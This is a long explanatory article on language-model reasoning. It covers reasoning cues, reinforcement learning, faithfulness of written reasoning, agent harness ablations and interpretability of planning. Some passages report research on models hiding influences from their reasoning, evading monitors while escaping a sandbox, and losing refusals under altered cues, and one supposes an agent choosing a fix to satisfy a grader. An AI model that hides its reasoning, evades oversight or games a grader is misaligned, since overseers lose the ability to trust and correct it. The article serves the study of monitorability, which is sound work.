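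| Opening after the paragraph break | Training text | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Chicken" | Unchanged | 2.4% |
| "Chicken" | "okay" replaced with "chicken" | 37.2% |
| "Okay" | "okay" replaced with "chicken" | 38.3% |
| "Okay" | Also edited so that "Okay" introduces questions | 0.2% |

In the unedited run, the model could invent a problem about chicken nuggets when its response had to begin with "Chicken". After the edit, it continued with a comma and "Let" or "so", then solved the original problem. Elsewhere, it still used "chicken" for the bird and the food.

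After the edit removed "Okay" from the midtraining data, the model became extremely unlikely to produce the word by itself, but reasoning still followed when the researchers supplied it. Supplying "Okay" already improved accuracy before midtraining, so part of its association with reasoning must come from the first stage of training. To redirect this association, the researchers replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents and retrained the model on them. The model then responded to "Okay" by writing a new question, and almost never solved the problem.

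The same approach worked on an instruction. Replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text raised accuracy with the prompt "Think duck duck goose" from 6% to 17%. With "Think step by step", the same model scored 15%. An instruction can therefore produce reasoning because of the text that accompanied it in training, even if its words don't describe reasoning.

This extends the account of in-context learning as recognising a kind of document. "Okay" after a paragraph break is strong evidence that the text is one of the reasoning examples, so the model continues it as one. Such cues also affect behaviour outside mathematics. On requests that a safe model should refuse, Olmo-3-7B gave harmful responses 0.2% of the time when it began with the reasoning cue, and 42.4% of the time when the spacing and punctuation around "Okay" were different. A refusal that looks like a moral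 judgement can therefore depend on which documents the opening of the response resembles.

The effect varies between models. Wang and colleagues found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B among the openings they tried. Their data edits cover only Olmo and SmolLM3, both already trained on synthetic reasoning examples.

### What reinforcement learning adds

If a two-token cue can match reinforcement learning, the training may mainly make that cue more likely. Wang and colleagues found evidence for this: reinforcement learning raised the cue's probability from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. The base and trained versions of each model differed most at the first two tokens of a response. After that, they made similar predictions when given the same preceding text. The base version of Olmo reached the trained version's accuracy when it continued from an opening that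 the trained version had written.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found a similar result with a different method. They froze all of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's weights and used reinforcement learning to train a single vector, which they added to the activations of its last layer. This closed more than half of the gap to full training. The vector mostly made the model begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of what the vector achieved. In a Llama model, the opening word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

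The first tokens can't be the whole explanation, because a model that reasons well also has to check a result or change its approach at the right moment. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied nine pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a version trained to reason. For each pair, they built a hybrid in the following way:

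1. They sorted the sentences in the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result, according to the activations behind them.
2. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of sentence when added to its activations.
3. The base model then wrote the solution. Wherever the trained model would have preferred a different next token, the trained model's activations selected a category and the software added the corresponding vector to the base model.

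The paper measures how much of the trained model's advantage over the base model the hybrid recovers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the version trained by reinforcement learning 97.2%. The hybrid therefore recovered (95.5 − 69.5) / (97.2 − 69.5), or 94%, of the advantage.

The hybrids recovered about 76% of the advantage of models trained by reinforcement learning, averaged over three sets of problems, and were steered at only 5% to 12% of tokens. They recovered an average of about 11% of the advantage of models that had learned by imitating a teacher's written solutions. That average appears to include QwQ-32B, which imitated examples first and went through reinforcement learning afterwards. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already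 has, whereas imitation can teach it new ones.

The control tests support the first part. Choosing categories at random reduced recovery to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrids worse than the base models. But the hybrid relies heavily on the trained model, which processes every token and determines when to intervene, and some of the skill may lie in that timing. The low figure for imitation is also ambiguous, since the method may have failed to find the right vectors.

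An earlier experiment shows how a new behaviour can use a representation the base model already has. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, where a model stops and tries another approach, often after writing "Wait". They ran the same reasoning texts through the base model Llama-3.1-8B and through a version trained on a teacher model's reasoning. They then computed a vector from the base model's activations shortly before each backtracking event. Adding this vector to the trained model caused more backtracking. Neither this vector nor one computed from the trained model caused backtracking when added to the base model.

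So the base model already represented something relevant, and training connected it to a behaviour. The vector seems to stand for something more abstract than the word "wait", because it did not work by directly making that word more likely. Ward and colleagues tested only one trained model and found cases of backtracking without the vector, so they have identified at most part of the mechanism. It is also hard to say whether this counts as a new ability, since the base model already had the representation but could not be pushed into using it to backtrack.

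Reinforcement learning can probably teach new abilities too. In the simple training rule for the discount test, an attempt changes the weights only if its reward differs from the average. If all eight attempts fail, nothing changes, so training has to start with problems the model sometimes gets right. It can then gradually build up to much harder ones. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 170,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model will complete it 35% of the time. People using the base model would almost never have seen the solution, so the ability is new in practice, even if one could say the model had it all along because it gave the solution a probability above zero.

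The chess program AlphaZero is an extreme case of reinforcement learning adding an ability. It began with random moves and became stronger than any human through reinforcement learning on games against itself. It would be odd to say that the untrained program could already play chess just because random play has some chance of producing every winning move. The results for language models don't rule out a smaller effect of this kind. On MATH-500, the hybrid built from the largest base model recovered 60% of the advantage from reinforcement learning, and the other 40% is still unexplained. Wang and colleagues also limit their claim to reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, and accept that longer training in several stages may add abilities that no cue can elicit.

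### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

A model may need written steps to reach an answer even if those steps don't accurately describe how it got there. The theorems about transformers require only that the text contain usable intermediate results, not that a person could understand it or that it include everything that influenced the answer.

Researchers test whether written reasoning reveals what influenced an answer by planting an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of worked examples. In one version, the correct option in every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, including ones where it was wrong. Their explanations justified (A) using the content of the question and did not mention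 the pattern.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had very probably caused the switch. In most of these cases, the written reasoning did not mention the hint.

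He and colleagues cite both experiments as evidence that written reasoning often omits the true reasons, which is consistent with their own results. When a question includes a hint, the model can copy the suggested answer in a single pass, so the reasoning it writes first may not affect the answer. A small network following 100 card instructions has no such shortcut, so its written steps have to contain the running result. Written reasoning is therefore most trustworthy where the model couldn't have produced the answer without it, but even then it may leave something out. For example, an agent might correctly work through a hard repair and never mention that it chose the repair because it would satisfy the grader.

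Written reasoning can leave out an influence without being a lie, because the network can be influenced by a pattern that it has no tendency to write about. People often can't name what swayed them either. The tests cover only influences that the researchers planted, so they don't show how often reasoning leaves out the real cause in ordinary use.

Recent models can do more without writing anything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the accompanying technical report, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

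凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary, reports that the institute had models answer mathematics problems without writing any working. The institute measured difficulty by how long a strong student competitor would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed problems of about 6 minutes.

These results are consistent with the theorems, which concern how much sequential work a problem needs as it gets longer. A problem may take a student 40 minutes because it requires an unusual idea or a lot of routine algebra, and a large network may recognise the idea at once and do much of the algebra in parallel. The results also mean that the written steps are less informative. If a model can solve a 40-minute problem in its activations, it could also make many of an agent's everyday decisions there, and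 a reader of the log would see only the outcome.

The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep doing it over tens of thousands of words. According to 凤凰网, the finding applies only when a model receives an explicit instruction, and the institute has no data on how often models leave content out of their reasoning in real use.

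Monitoring only an agent's actions is a weaker safeguard. In another of the institute's tests, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what they can reach, while a monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the many runs in which the model refused to try, and the version tested had its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

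### Thoughtful style and useful steps

Models can write in a deliberative style without doing the computation, and vice versa. When Olmo-3-7B had to begin its responses with the word "Problem", it scored 6.3% on MATH-500. In one of these responses, it restated the task and listed steps under the heading "Fine-grained rationale", but never calculated the answer. The small transformers that tracked rearrangements wrote only bare results, without any deliberation, yet all their accuracy above chance depended on those written results.

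Learned phrasing and useful work often occur together. Phrases such as "let me double-check" appeared in 97% of Olmo's responses after the "Okay" cue and in 5% of those that began with "To". The model probably writes such phrases because its training examples contained them. But a check that follows one can still catch a mistake, because the model computes something new and the result enters the context. That the model learned the style by association isn't evidence that the work is fake, though useful work doesn't show that the model wanted to be careful either.

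In the shop example, the agent might write "the total is too high, so perhaps the discount never applies" before it opens `discount.py`. To test whether this sentence affects what the agent does next, a researcher could change the second half to "so perhaps the test is out of date" and let the agent continue. If it opens the test file instead, the sentence influenced its choice, whatever habit of writing produced it. If it still opens `discount.py`, the choice must come from something else in the context or from computation that the model never wrote down.

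## What changes when parts of an agent are removed

Researchers can test a harness much as they test a sentence of written reasoning. In an ablation, they switch off one component, such as the stored plan, run the same model on the same tasks, and compare the results. This can show how much of an agent's apparent planning comes from the program around the model.

Comparing finished products can show that the harness matters, but not which component is responsible, because complete harnesses differ in several components at once. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues for agents to fix. With the model held fixed, the best harness scored 19.4 percentage points above the worst, nearly as large a gap as the 22.8 points between Claude models in one fixed harness. The ranking of harnesses can also change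 with the model. Fan and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.5 did best in OpenHands and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in another open-source harness, SWE-agent.

According to Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a fair ablation must keep the model version, prompt, token budget and scoring the same, and the agent must actually use the component being tested. One task in Jarmak's benchmark looked ideal for testing a tool, but the agent worked for 41 turns without calling it, so the result provided no evidence about the tool.

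Both versions should also attempt the same tasks, so that researchers can compare the outcomes task by task. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks with a plan and 55 without. If it solved five tasks only with the plan and none only without it, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time (2 × ½⁵) if the plan had no effect. If it solved ten only with the plan and five only without it, the chance would be about 30%, even though the totals are the same. Scores also vary between runs, so small differences need particular care. Jarmak cites a study of 60,000 agent runs in which the score could shift by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run the researchers counted.

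### When the context window fills up

Fan and colleagues tested Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model in three sizes, with 30, 120 and 550 billion weights, and Mistral Medium 3.5, with 128 billion. The tasks were the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and the 89 command-line jobs in Terminal-Bench 2.1. For each of the eight pairs of model and benchmark, they combined five ways of managing the context with four window sizes, then added one setting without the plan and one with only a shell. This gave 22 settings per pair, or 176 in total.

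One of the five ways of handling a full window was to do nothing and let the run fail. The other four used stubs, summaries or both. With a window of 32,000 tokens, agents using these four solved 35.7 percentage points more of the SWE-bench issues than agents that did nothing, averaged over the models. The gain fell to 15.9 points at 64,000 tokens, 5.5 at 96,000 and 2.7 at 128,000. On Terminal-Bench, it fell from 9.5 points to 2.8.

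Most of the gain came from runs that would otherwise have ended early. Without context management, 78.7% of SWE-bench runs overflowed the smallest window and 8.7% overflowed the largest. With the smallest window, the largest Nemotron solved only 6.4% of the issues, fewer than the 9.4% solved by the smallest Nemotron. With stubs and summaries together, the largest Nemotron solved 55.6%. It could repair code equally well in both cases, but most unmanaged runs ended while the agent was still looking for the faulty code.

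Runs with context management went through the same phases in similar proportions, but lasted longer. Context management therefore made the agents more persistent without much changing how they worked. Someone who saw only the logs might think that one agent was more determined than the other.

In some settings, the agent had a tool for recalling old tool outputs after the harness had replaced them with stubs, but it hardly ever used it. No model called the tool in 36 of the 64 settings that included it, and use fell from 0.54 calls per task in the smallest context window to 0.007 in the largest. Compared directly with stubs alone, stubs with recall did better in 15 cases, worse in 14 and the same in three.

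### What a written plan adds

The table shows how adding the stored plan affected Fan and colleagues' SWE-bench results, with a 128,000-token window and both stubs and summaries in use.

| Model | Issues solved, without → with plan | Cost per issue | Runs that ended without an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3, 30 billion weights | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 | 68.6% → 27.8% |
| Nemotron-3, 120 billion | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 | 15.6% → 24.4% |
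| Nemotron-3, 550 billion | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 | 1.4% → 2.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 | 2.0% → 1.2% |

Only the first model's change in success is statistically significant. Its median run lasted 40 turns with the plan and five without it, and most runs without the plan ended before the model had changed any code.

The plan seems to have made this model try more often without making its attempts better. Without the plan, the model edited something in 31.4% of runs and solved the issue in 13.6%, so about 43% of the runs with an edit succeeded. With the plan, it edited something in 72.2% of runs, and about 35% of those succeeded. The extra attempts may have been on harder issues, so the plan may still have helped with the repairs themselves. But the near-doubling of the overall success rate is weak evidence that the plan taught the model how to fix code.

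The two strongest models made edits even without the plan, but the plan shortened their runs. The median fell from 108 turns to 74 for the largest Nemotron and from 68 to 53 for Mistral. Most of the turns they dropped were checks after the edit, which Fan and colleagues describe as redundant. The small change in success fits that description. The plan may have worked mainly as a sign that the job was finished, since a closing message is a natural continuation after a list of completed items.

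The comparison can't isolate the effect of the list, because switching the plan off also removed the instructions about planning, the reminder on the first turn, the tool for updating the list and the repeated insertion of the list into the context. Any of these might have kept the smallest model working.

### Calls to tools that no longer exist

Fan and colleagues also removed the tools for reading, searching and editing files and left the agent with a shell, which can do all of these things. The smallest model's success on SWE-bench fell from 25.2% to 10.2%. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its runs ended after it called tools that the harness no longer offered, and the average run fell from 71 turns to 15.

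The context in these runs described the shell and included an instruction to use it for every file operation, but the model kept producing calls it had learned in training. The weights determined the behaviour despite the instruction. Persistence alone is therefore a poor test for an internal goal. A habit of writing `read_file` can survive a change of instructions, but we wouldn't say that the model has the goal of calling it.

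The largest Nemotron did better with only the shell. Its success rate rose by 3.6 points on SWE-bench and 5.6 on Terminal-Bench, and its costs fell by 53% and 30%. It combined several operations in one command, and the median size of its largest edit rose from 18 lines to 54. With only the shell, Mistral's success rate fell from 68.6% to 45.4% on SWE-bench but rose from 37.1% to 43.8% on Terminal-Bench, where it had already been doing most of its work through the shell.

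In this ablation, the agents with only a shell lost both the file tools and the automatic error check that those tools triggered after each edit. Each setting ran only once per task, and Terminal-Bench has just 89 tasks, so many of the differences there could be due to chance.

### Testing every combination

Removing one part from a full harness can give a misleading measure of that part's effect if the parts affect one another. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) therefore tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. One set of tasks came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one source. The score measures how closely the words in an answer match those in the correct answer, with 1 being a perfect match.

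In one run with Llama-3.1-8B, adding planning to an agent that had only tools lowered its score from 0.284 to 0.204. When Liu removed planning from the full agent, the score barely changed, going from 0.210 to 0.213, perhaps because the other components were already lowering it in a similar way. An ordinary ablation, which only removes components from the full agent, would have suggested that planning makes almost no difference.

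Liu measured each component's contribution using the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. The five components can be added one at a time in 120 possible orders, and a component's Shapley value is the average change in score when it is added, taken over all those orders. The value for planning was −0.029, so planning instructions lowered the score on average. The value for tools was +0.177, and the other three were between −0.016 and +0.028. Over ten repetitions on selected combinations, an agent with only tools averaged 0.233 and one with all five components averaged 0.177.

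No combination was best everywhere. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the combination of tools, structured reasoning and reflection did best, solving 43%, compared with 24% for all five components and 22% for tools alone. With Llama-3.1-70B on HotpotQA, adding reflection to tools raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441, although it had lowered the smaller model's score in the same kind of run. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the choice of components made almost no difference, and every combination Liu tried scored between 0.395 and 0.398. That result comes from one run of eight combinations, and all the models in the study are small or old by late 2026.

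The components were also much simpler than their names suggest. "Planning" was a short paragraph asking the model to plan its search before each action. "Memory" was a paragraph asking it to keep track of what it had found, with no searchable store. The estimated value of tools is probably too high, because the tool instructions also contained the command for submitting an answer, so agents without those instructions had no proper way to finish.

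Liu's agents had only four steps per question, so they had little to keep track of with a plan. This may be why planning hurt Liu's small model but helped the smallest model in Fan and colleagues' study, which had up to 300 steps and received its list again at every turn. The two studies used "planning" for different interventions, and neither result shows whether planning in general helps an agent.

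### Memory helps unevenly

Removing memory lowers some agents' scores. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) describes a harness whose memory stores lessons about recovering from failures. Disabling that memory lowered the harness's average score from 83.09 to 77.34.

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (September 2025) reports the company's own tests of two features it was launching. Context editing, which clears old tool results, improved performance on an internal set of search tasks by 29% over the baseline. Adding a memory tool, which lets the model keep files outside the context, brought the improvement to 39%. If these are relative gains, memory raised the score by about 8% over context editing alone (1.39 / 1.29), so most of the improvement came from clearing old text. Anthropic gives neither the baseline score nor a result for memory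 alone, and it has an interest in the features looking useful. In a separate 100-turn web search test, context editing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have run out of context.

*AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) found a less clear benefit from stored notes. Models did household tasks in a simulator, such as washing a mug and putting it away. At each turn, the model wrote a plan for all the remaining steps, but the software carried out only the first one and then showed the model the new scene. The model could also write a list of things to remember, which the software included in the next turn. Removing these notes had mixed effects across models, even though the notes looked good and listed the completed, current and remaining steps. Tupini and colleagues draw no strong conclusion.

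Feedback mattered more consistently. Every model did better when the software explained why an action had failed, for instance that a mug has to be in the sink before it can be cleaned. Some models scored at least as well with these messages and no images as they did with images and only a success or failure mark. When an agent changes its plan sensibly after a mistake, an informative error message may therefore be a large part of the reason.

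Shortening the context can also remove information the agent needs. Hu and colleagues added context compression to a minimal harness for ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild an existing program from scratch. Scores fell by 4.86 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.85 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, probably because compression removed detailed requirements that the agents needed later. These results are compatible with the large gains that Fan and colleagues found in small windows, where runs usually stopped if the context wasn't shortened.

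A memory's usefulness also depends on what the model writes in it. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares models playing Pokémon with a folder for notes. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only reached the second town and had written 31 files, including two with nearly identical notes on caterpillar Pokémon. At the same point, Claude Opus 4.6 had three gym badges and ten organised files, and had listed lessons from its own failures. On a web search benchmark with the same compaction setup, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43%, Opus 4.5 scored 68% and Opus 4.6 scored 84%. Some of that difference comes from search skill, but Anthropic also credits better choices about what to keep.

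### Stronger models need some parts less

Several of these results suggest that a better model can do without parts of the harness that a weaker one needs. Only the smallest Nemotron needed the stored plan to get as far as making an edit. When Hu and colleagues compared whole harnesses on SWE-bench Pro, another set of coding issues, OpenCode's lead over the minimal mini-SWE-agent narrowed from 6.00 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. *Gamma* (2026) reports the same trend for a robot that has to remember earlier events. A harness that checks the robot's notes added 25.1 points with a model of 0.8 billion weights and 14.8 points with one of 9 billion.

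An engineer at Anthropic tried removing parts of a harness used with two versions of Claude. The harness had a planner that expanded a short request into a full specification, a builder that worked on one feature at a time, and an evaluator that tested the result. Removing several parts at once made the results worse and didn't show which parts had mattered, so the engineer began removing them one by one. Claude Opus 4.5 had needed the work divided into features, but Opus 4.6 worked coherently for more than two hours without that division. The planner still helped, because without it the builder started work straight away and produced an application with fewer features. These are one engineer's judgements about a few applications, without repeated runs or controlled scores.

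The planner in this harness was also a Claude model, given different instructions. The model could therefore already write a good specification, but it tended not to when it received only the short request, and the harness added the step of writing one first.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached its context limit. The behaviour looks as if it has a motive, and the company calls it "context anxiety". Engineers dealt with it by clearing the context and starting again from a handoff note. Opus 4.5 no longer showed the behaviour, so the resets became unnecessary.

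The most likely explanation is that models have learned in training to do some of the work the harness used to do. Developers have trained many recent models on jobs like those in SWE-bench, and Hu and colleagues suggest that this makes them less dependent on the harness for such jobs. But the trend doesn't hold for every task or model family. On ProgramBench and on GitTaskBench, a set of more open-ended jobs, only the stronger models made good use of the complex harness. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode helped the weakest DeepSeek model very little, the middle ones more and the strongest hardly at all. A model may have to be fairly capable to use a complex harness, and may stop needing one only when it becomes very capable.

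Model size is also a poor proxy for training. The models in these studies were trained on different material and with different tools, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a change in the weights as cleanly as an ablation isolates the effect of a change in the harness. A model that works well without a stored plan doesn't necessarily have a plan in its activations. It could write its plan into the transcript as it goes, or choose each step well from the results so far. All these ablations also left the task in the context, so they provide evidence about planning and persistence, but very little about whether a model has a goal of its own.

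### Equal scores can hide different behaviour

An ablation that reports only the success rate can miss what a component does. For the largest Nemotron, removing the plan changed the success rate by two points, which could easily be noise, but it lengthened the median run by 34 turns. Counting a specific mistake comes much closer to showing what an agent's memory is for. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) counted the tasks in which the agent made at least three observations whose results it already knew. That number rose from 14 to 48 when the model could no longer see the agent's record of earlier observations.

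A score can also change for reasons other than the removal. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) removed the part of a harness that checks whether each action on a computer screen has worked. The agent lost two points out of 49, but the logs did not show that a missing check caused those losses. Each setting was run only once, so the losses may have been due to chance.

Hu and colleagues report that an agent in a fuller harness ran fewer trials on one task and more on another, and got better results on both. To rebuild the program jq, the agent in the minimal harness ran the original 133 times to see how it behaved, and its own version passed 25% of the tests. In the fuller harness, it ran the original 43 times and its version passed 68%. For the calendar program calcurse, the agent in the minimal harness ran the original only three times before writing its version.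 In the fuller harness it ran the original 45 times, and the pass rate rose from 62% to 75%. Changing the harness corrected behavior that an observer might call obsessive in the first case and overconfident in the second.

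## Looking inside the network for plans

Tests from the outside can't show whether a model that works well without a stored plan has a plan in its activations, the numbers inside the network as it writes. Researchers therefore record these numbers, then change some of them and see what happens to the text.

Most of these experiments use very small tasks, and the most common is writing a rhyming couplet. The two lines have to end in rhyming words, so the researchers know in advance where the difficult word will come. A model could write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

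### Reading activations and changing them

A probe, the small classifier that reads a fact from the activations, usually computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h holds the activations at one token and one layer, and p gives a probability for each possible answer, such as each word that might end the next line. Researchers adjust W and b until the probe predicts well, and they leave the language model as it is. If the probe also does well on new texts, h contains the information, and researchers can then intervene to test whether the network uses it.

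| Method | What the researcher does | What to expect if the network uses the information |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Sets one representation to zero | Behaviour that depends on it disappears |
| Steering | Adds a vector v at some strength α, so that h becomes h + αv | Behaviour shifts towards whatever v represents |
| Patching | Replaces h with the activations from another text | The output becomes more like the other text's |

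A researcher can run a model on a poem whose first line ends in "fear", save the activations at the line break, and insert them at the line break of a poem whose first line ends in "fright". If the model then writes a second line that rhymes with "fear", the network uses rhyme information from that position.

To ablate "rabbit", a researcher first has to find what represents it. One way is to train a transcoder, a second network that imitates the feed-forward part of a layer:

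z = f(W₁h + b₁), output ≈ W₂z + b₂

Researchers call the entries of z features. Training keeps most features at zero on any given text, which makes the others easier to label. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. They can also calculate how strongly each feature raises the others and draw the result as a circuit. The transcoder only approximates the model, so the circuit is a hypothesis that researchers have to test by intervening in the model itself.

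### Why a predictable word is not yet a plan

The model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on shows how a probe can mislead. To write the 6, the model has to represent the 4 it has just written. A probe on the activations at 4 could learn to predict the 12 that comes four numbers later by adding 8, even though the network itself may not represent 12 until it has written 10.

A careless intervention could also mislead researchers. If they replaced the activations at 4 with those from 20, the model would probably write 22, then 24, 26 and 28. This would change a number four places ahead, but only because each number follows from the one before.

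A reader halfway through a story can often guess what kind of thing will happen later, so one safeguard is to compare the probe with a predictor that sees only the text. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 2,000 stories written by four open models with 24 to 32 billion weights. Another model divided the stories into 23,355 events and labelled each one by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. The probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than guessing from the overall frequency of each type, but they clearly beat the text-only predictors only for the next event.

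Jung and colleagues also tried steering. Adding a vector for relationship events to one model, OLMo, changed the share of such events in its stories, but only at high strengths and with some loss of quality. The same procedure did not give comparable control over Gemma, even though the probes had predicted Gemma's events best.

Probes of written reasoning raise a similar problem. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that a probe can sometimes detect the final answer near the start of the reasoning. These early readings were less accurate than the answers the model gave without written reasoning, so they look more like a rough first guess than a worked-out plan.

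The amount of information activations contain about later tokens also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that this information faded quickly when models produced text from a formal grammar, but stayed high when they had to find a path. The activations also contained information about correct routes that the model did not take. They held 7.6 times as much information about such a route as about an unrelated decoy on short paths, and about 1.5 times as much on long paths. This suggests that the models represented the alternatives, but it doesn't show that they used this information.

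Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by two causal conditions on the model's representation of a later word. The representation must cause the model to produce that word at some point beyond the next token (forward planning), and it must cause the model to produce the earlier words that make that word fit (backward planning).

The model that counts in twos fails the second condition even if it represents 12 in advance, because it would have written 6, 8 and 10 anyway. The second condition is much harder to test than the first, and much of the dispute about latent planning is about whether and how studies tested it.

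### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, finding a word that fit both the rhyme and the meaning only when it reached the end of the line.

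When Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit", and the word "like" disappeared as well. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had strengthened features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable several words before "rabbit" appeared. This is backward planning, because the representation of the last word affected the words that led up to it.

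The researchers also suppressed the features for both rhyme words and injected one for "green", trying this at one token after another. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the injected word 70% of the time. The model usually wrote a sentence that fit the word, although the result didn't always rhyme. In a poem about a bot named Claude, for example, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green".

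These results show that the mechanism exists, but they are weaker evidence of how often the model uses it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed the features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. Their circuits gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples in the paper come from those successes.

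A year later, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same couplet on Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). They trained one copy of the model to describe activations in words and another to turn the description back into activations. The description of the activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that description, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference.

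The model then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The result is good evidence of forward planning, but the mouse line is weaker evidence of backward planning because its first five words are the same as in the rabbit line, and a comparison works as well with a mouse as with a rabbit.

### Writing "an" because "accountant" is coming

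Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat these experiments because they don't have Claude's weights. Hanna and Ameisen tested five open Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". For each article, they measured recall, the share of sentences needing that article for which the model predicted it.

All five models predicted "a" in more than 80% of the sentences that needed it. The two smallest always predicted "a", so their recall for "an" was zero. Recall for "an" rose at 4 billion weights and again at 8 billion, but passed 80% only at 14 billion.

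The smaller models could fail even when they were able to work out the coming word. In another task, the models had to continue the text "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". Models with fewer than 14 billion weights could work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb, so they still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

In the article task, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that were active at "is" and represented the upcoming noun. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Zeroing the features made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", which is the usual article and may not require any planning. Boosting random features didn't help.

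The boosting also worked on the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, so these models seem to have an early version of the mechanism. When they wrongly produced "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly produced "an".

Boosting the "accountant" feature might raise "an" directly, without any step that works out which article the noun needs. This would happen if the numbers that represent "accountant" happened to point in nearly the same direction as the output weights for "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the planning features while holding all the other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, and boosting hurt as often as it helped, so a large part of the effect must pass through other features, such as ones that promote "a" or "an".

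The model could also be treating some common phrases, such as "an accountant", as one long word. But that is a poor explanation of "is 1 dog left", where the verb depends on the result of a subtraction.

The plans in these tasks cover two or three tokens. To test planning over a longer span, Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines of couplets to complete. The largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. Its circuits showed little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Towards the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused the model to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve its sound.

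They tested both conditions by suppressing the features for the first line's rhyme and adding those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which satisfies the first condition. For the second, they removed the last word from both the steered line and the original line, then steered the model towards the new rhyme again as it completed each one. If the model had written the steered line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when completing the steered line than the original. It produced the rhyme about equally often in both.

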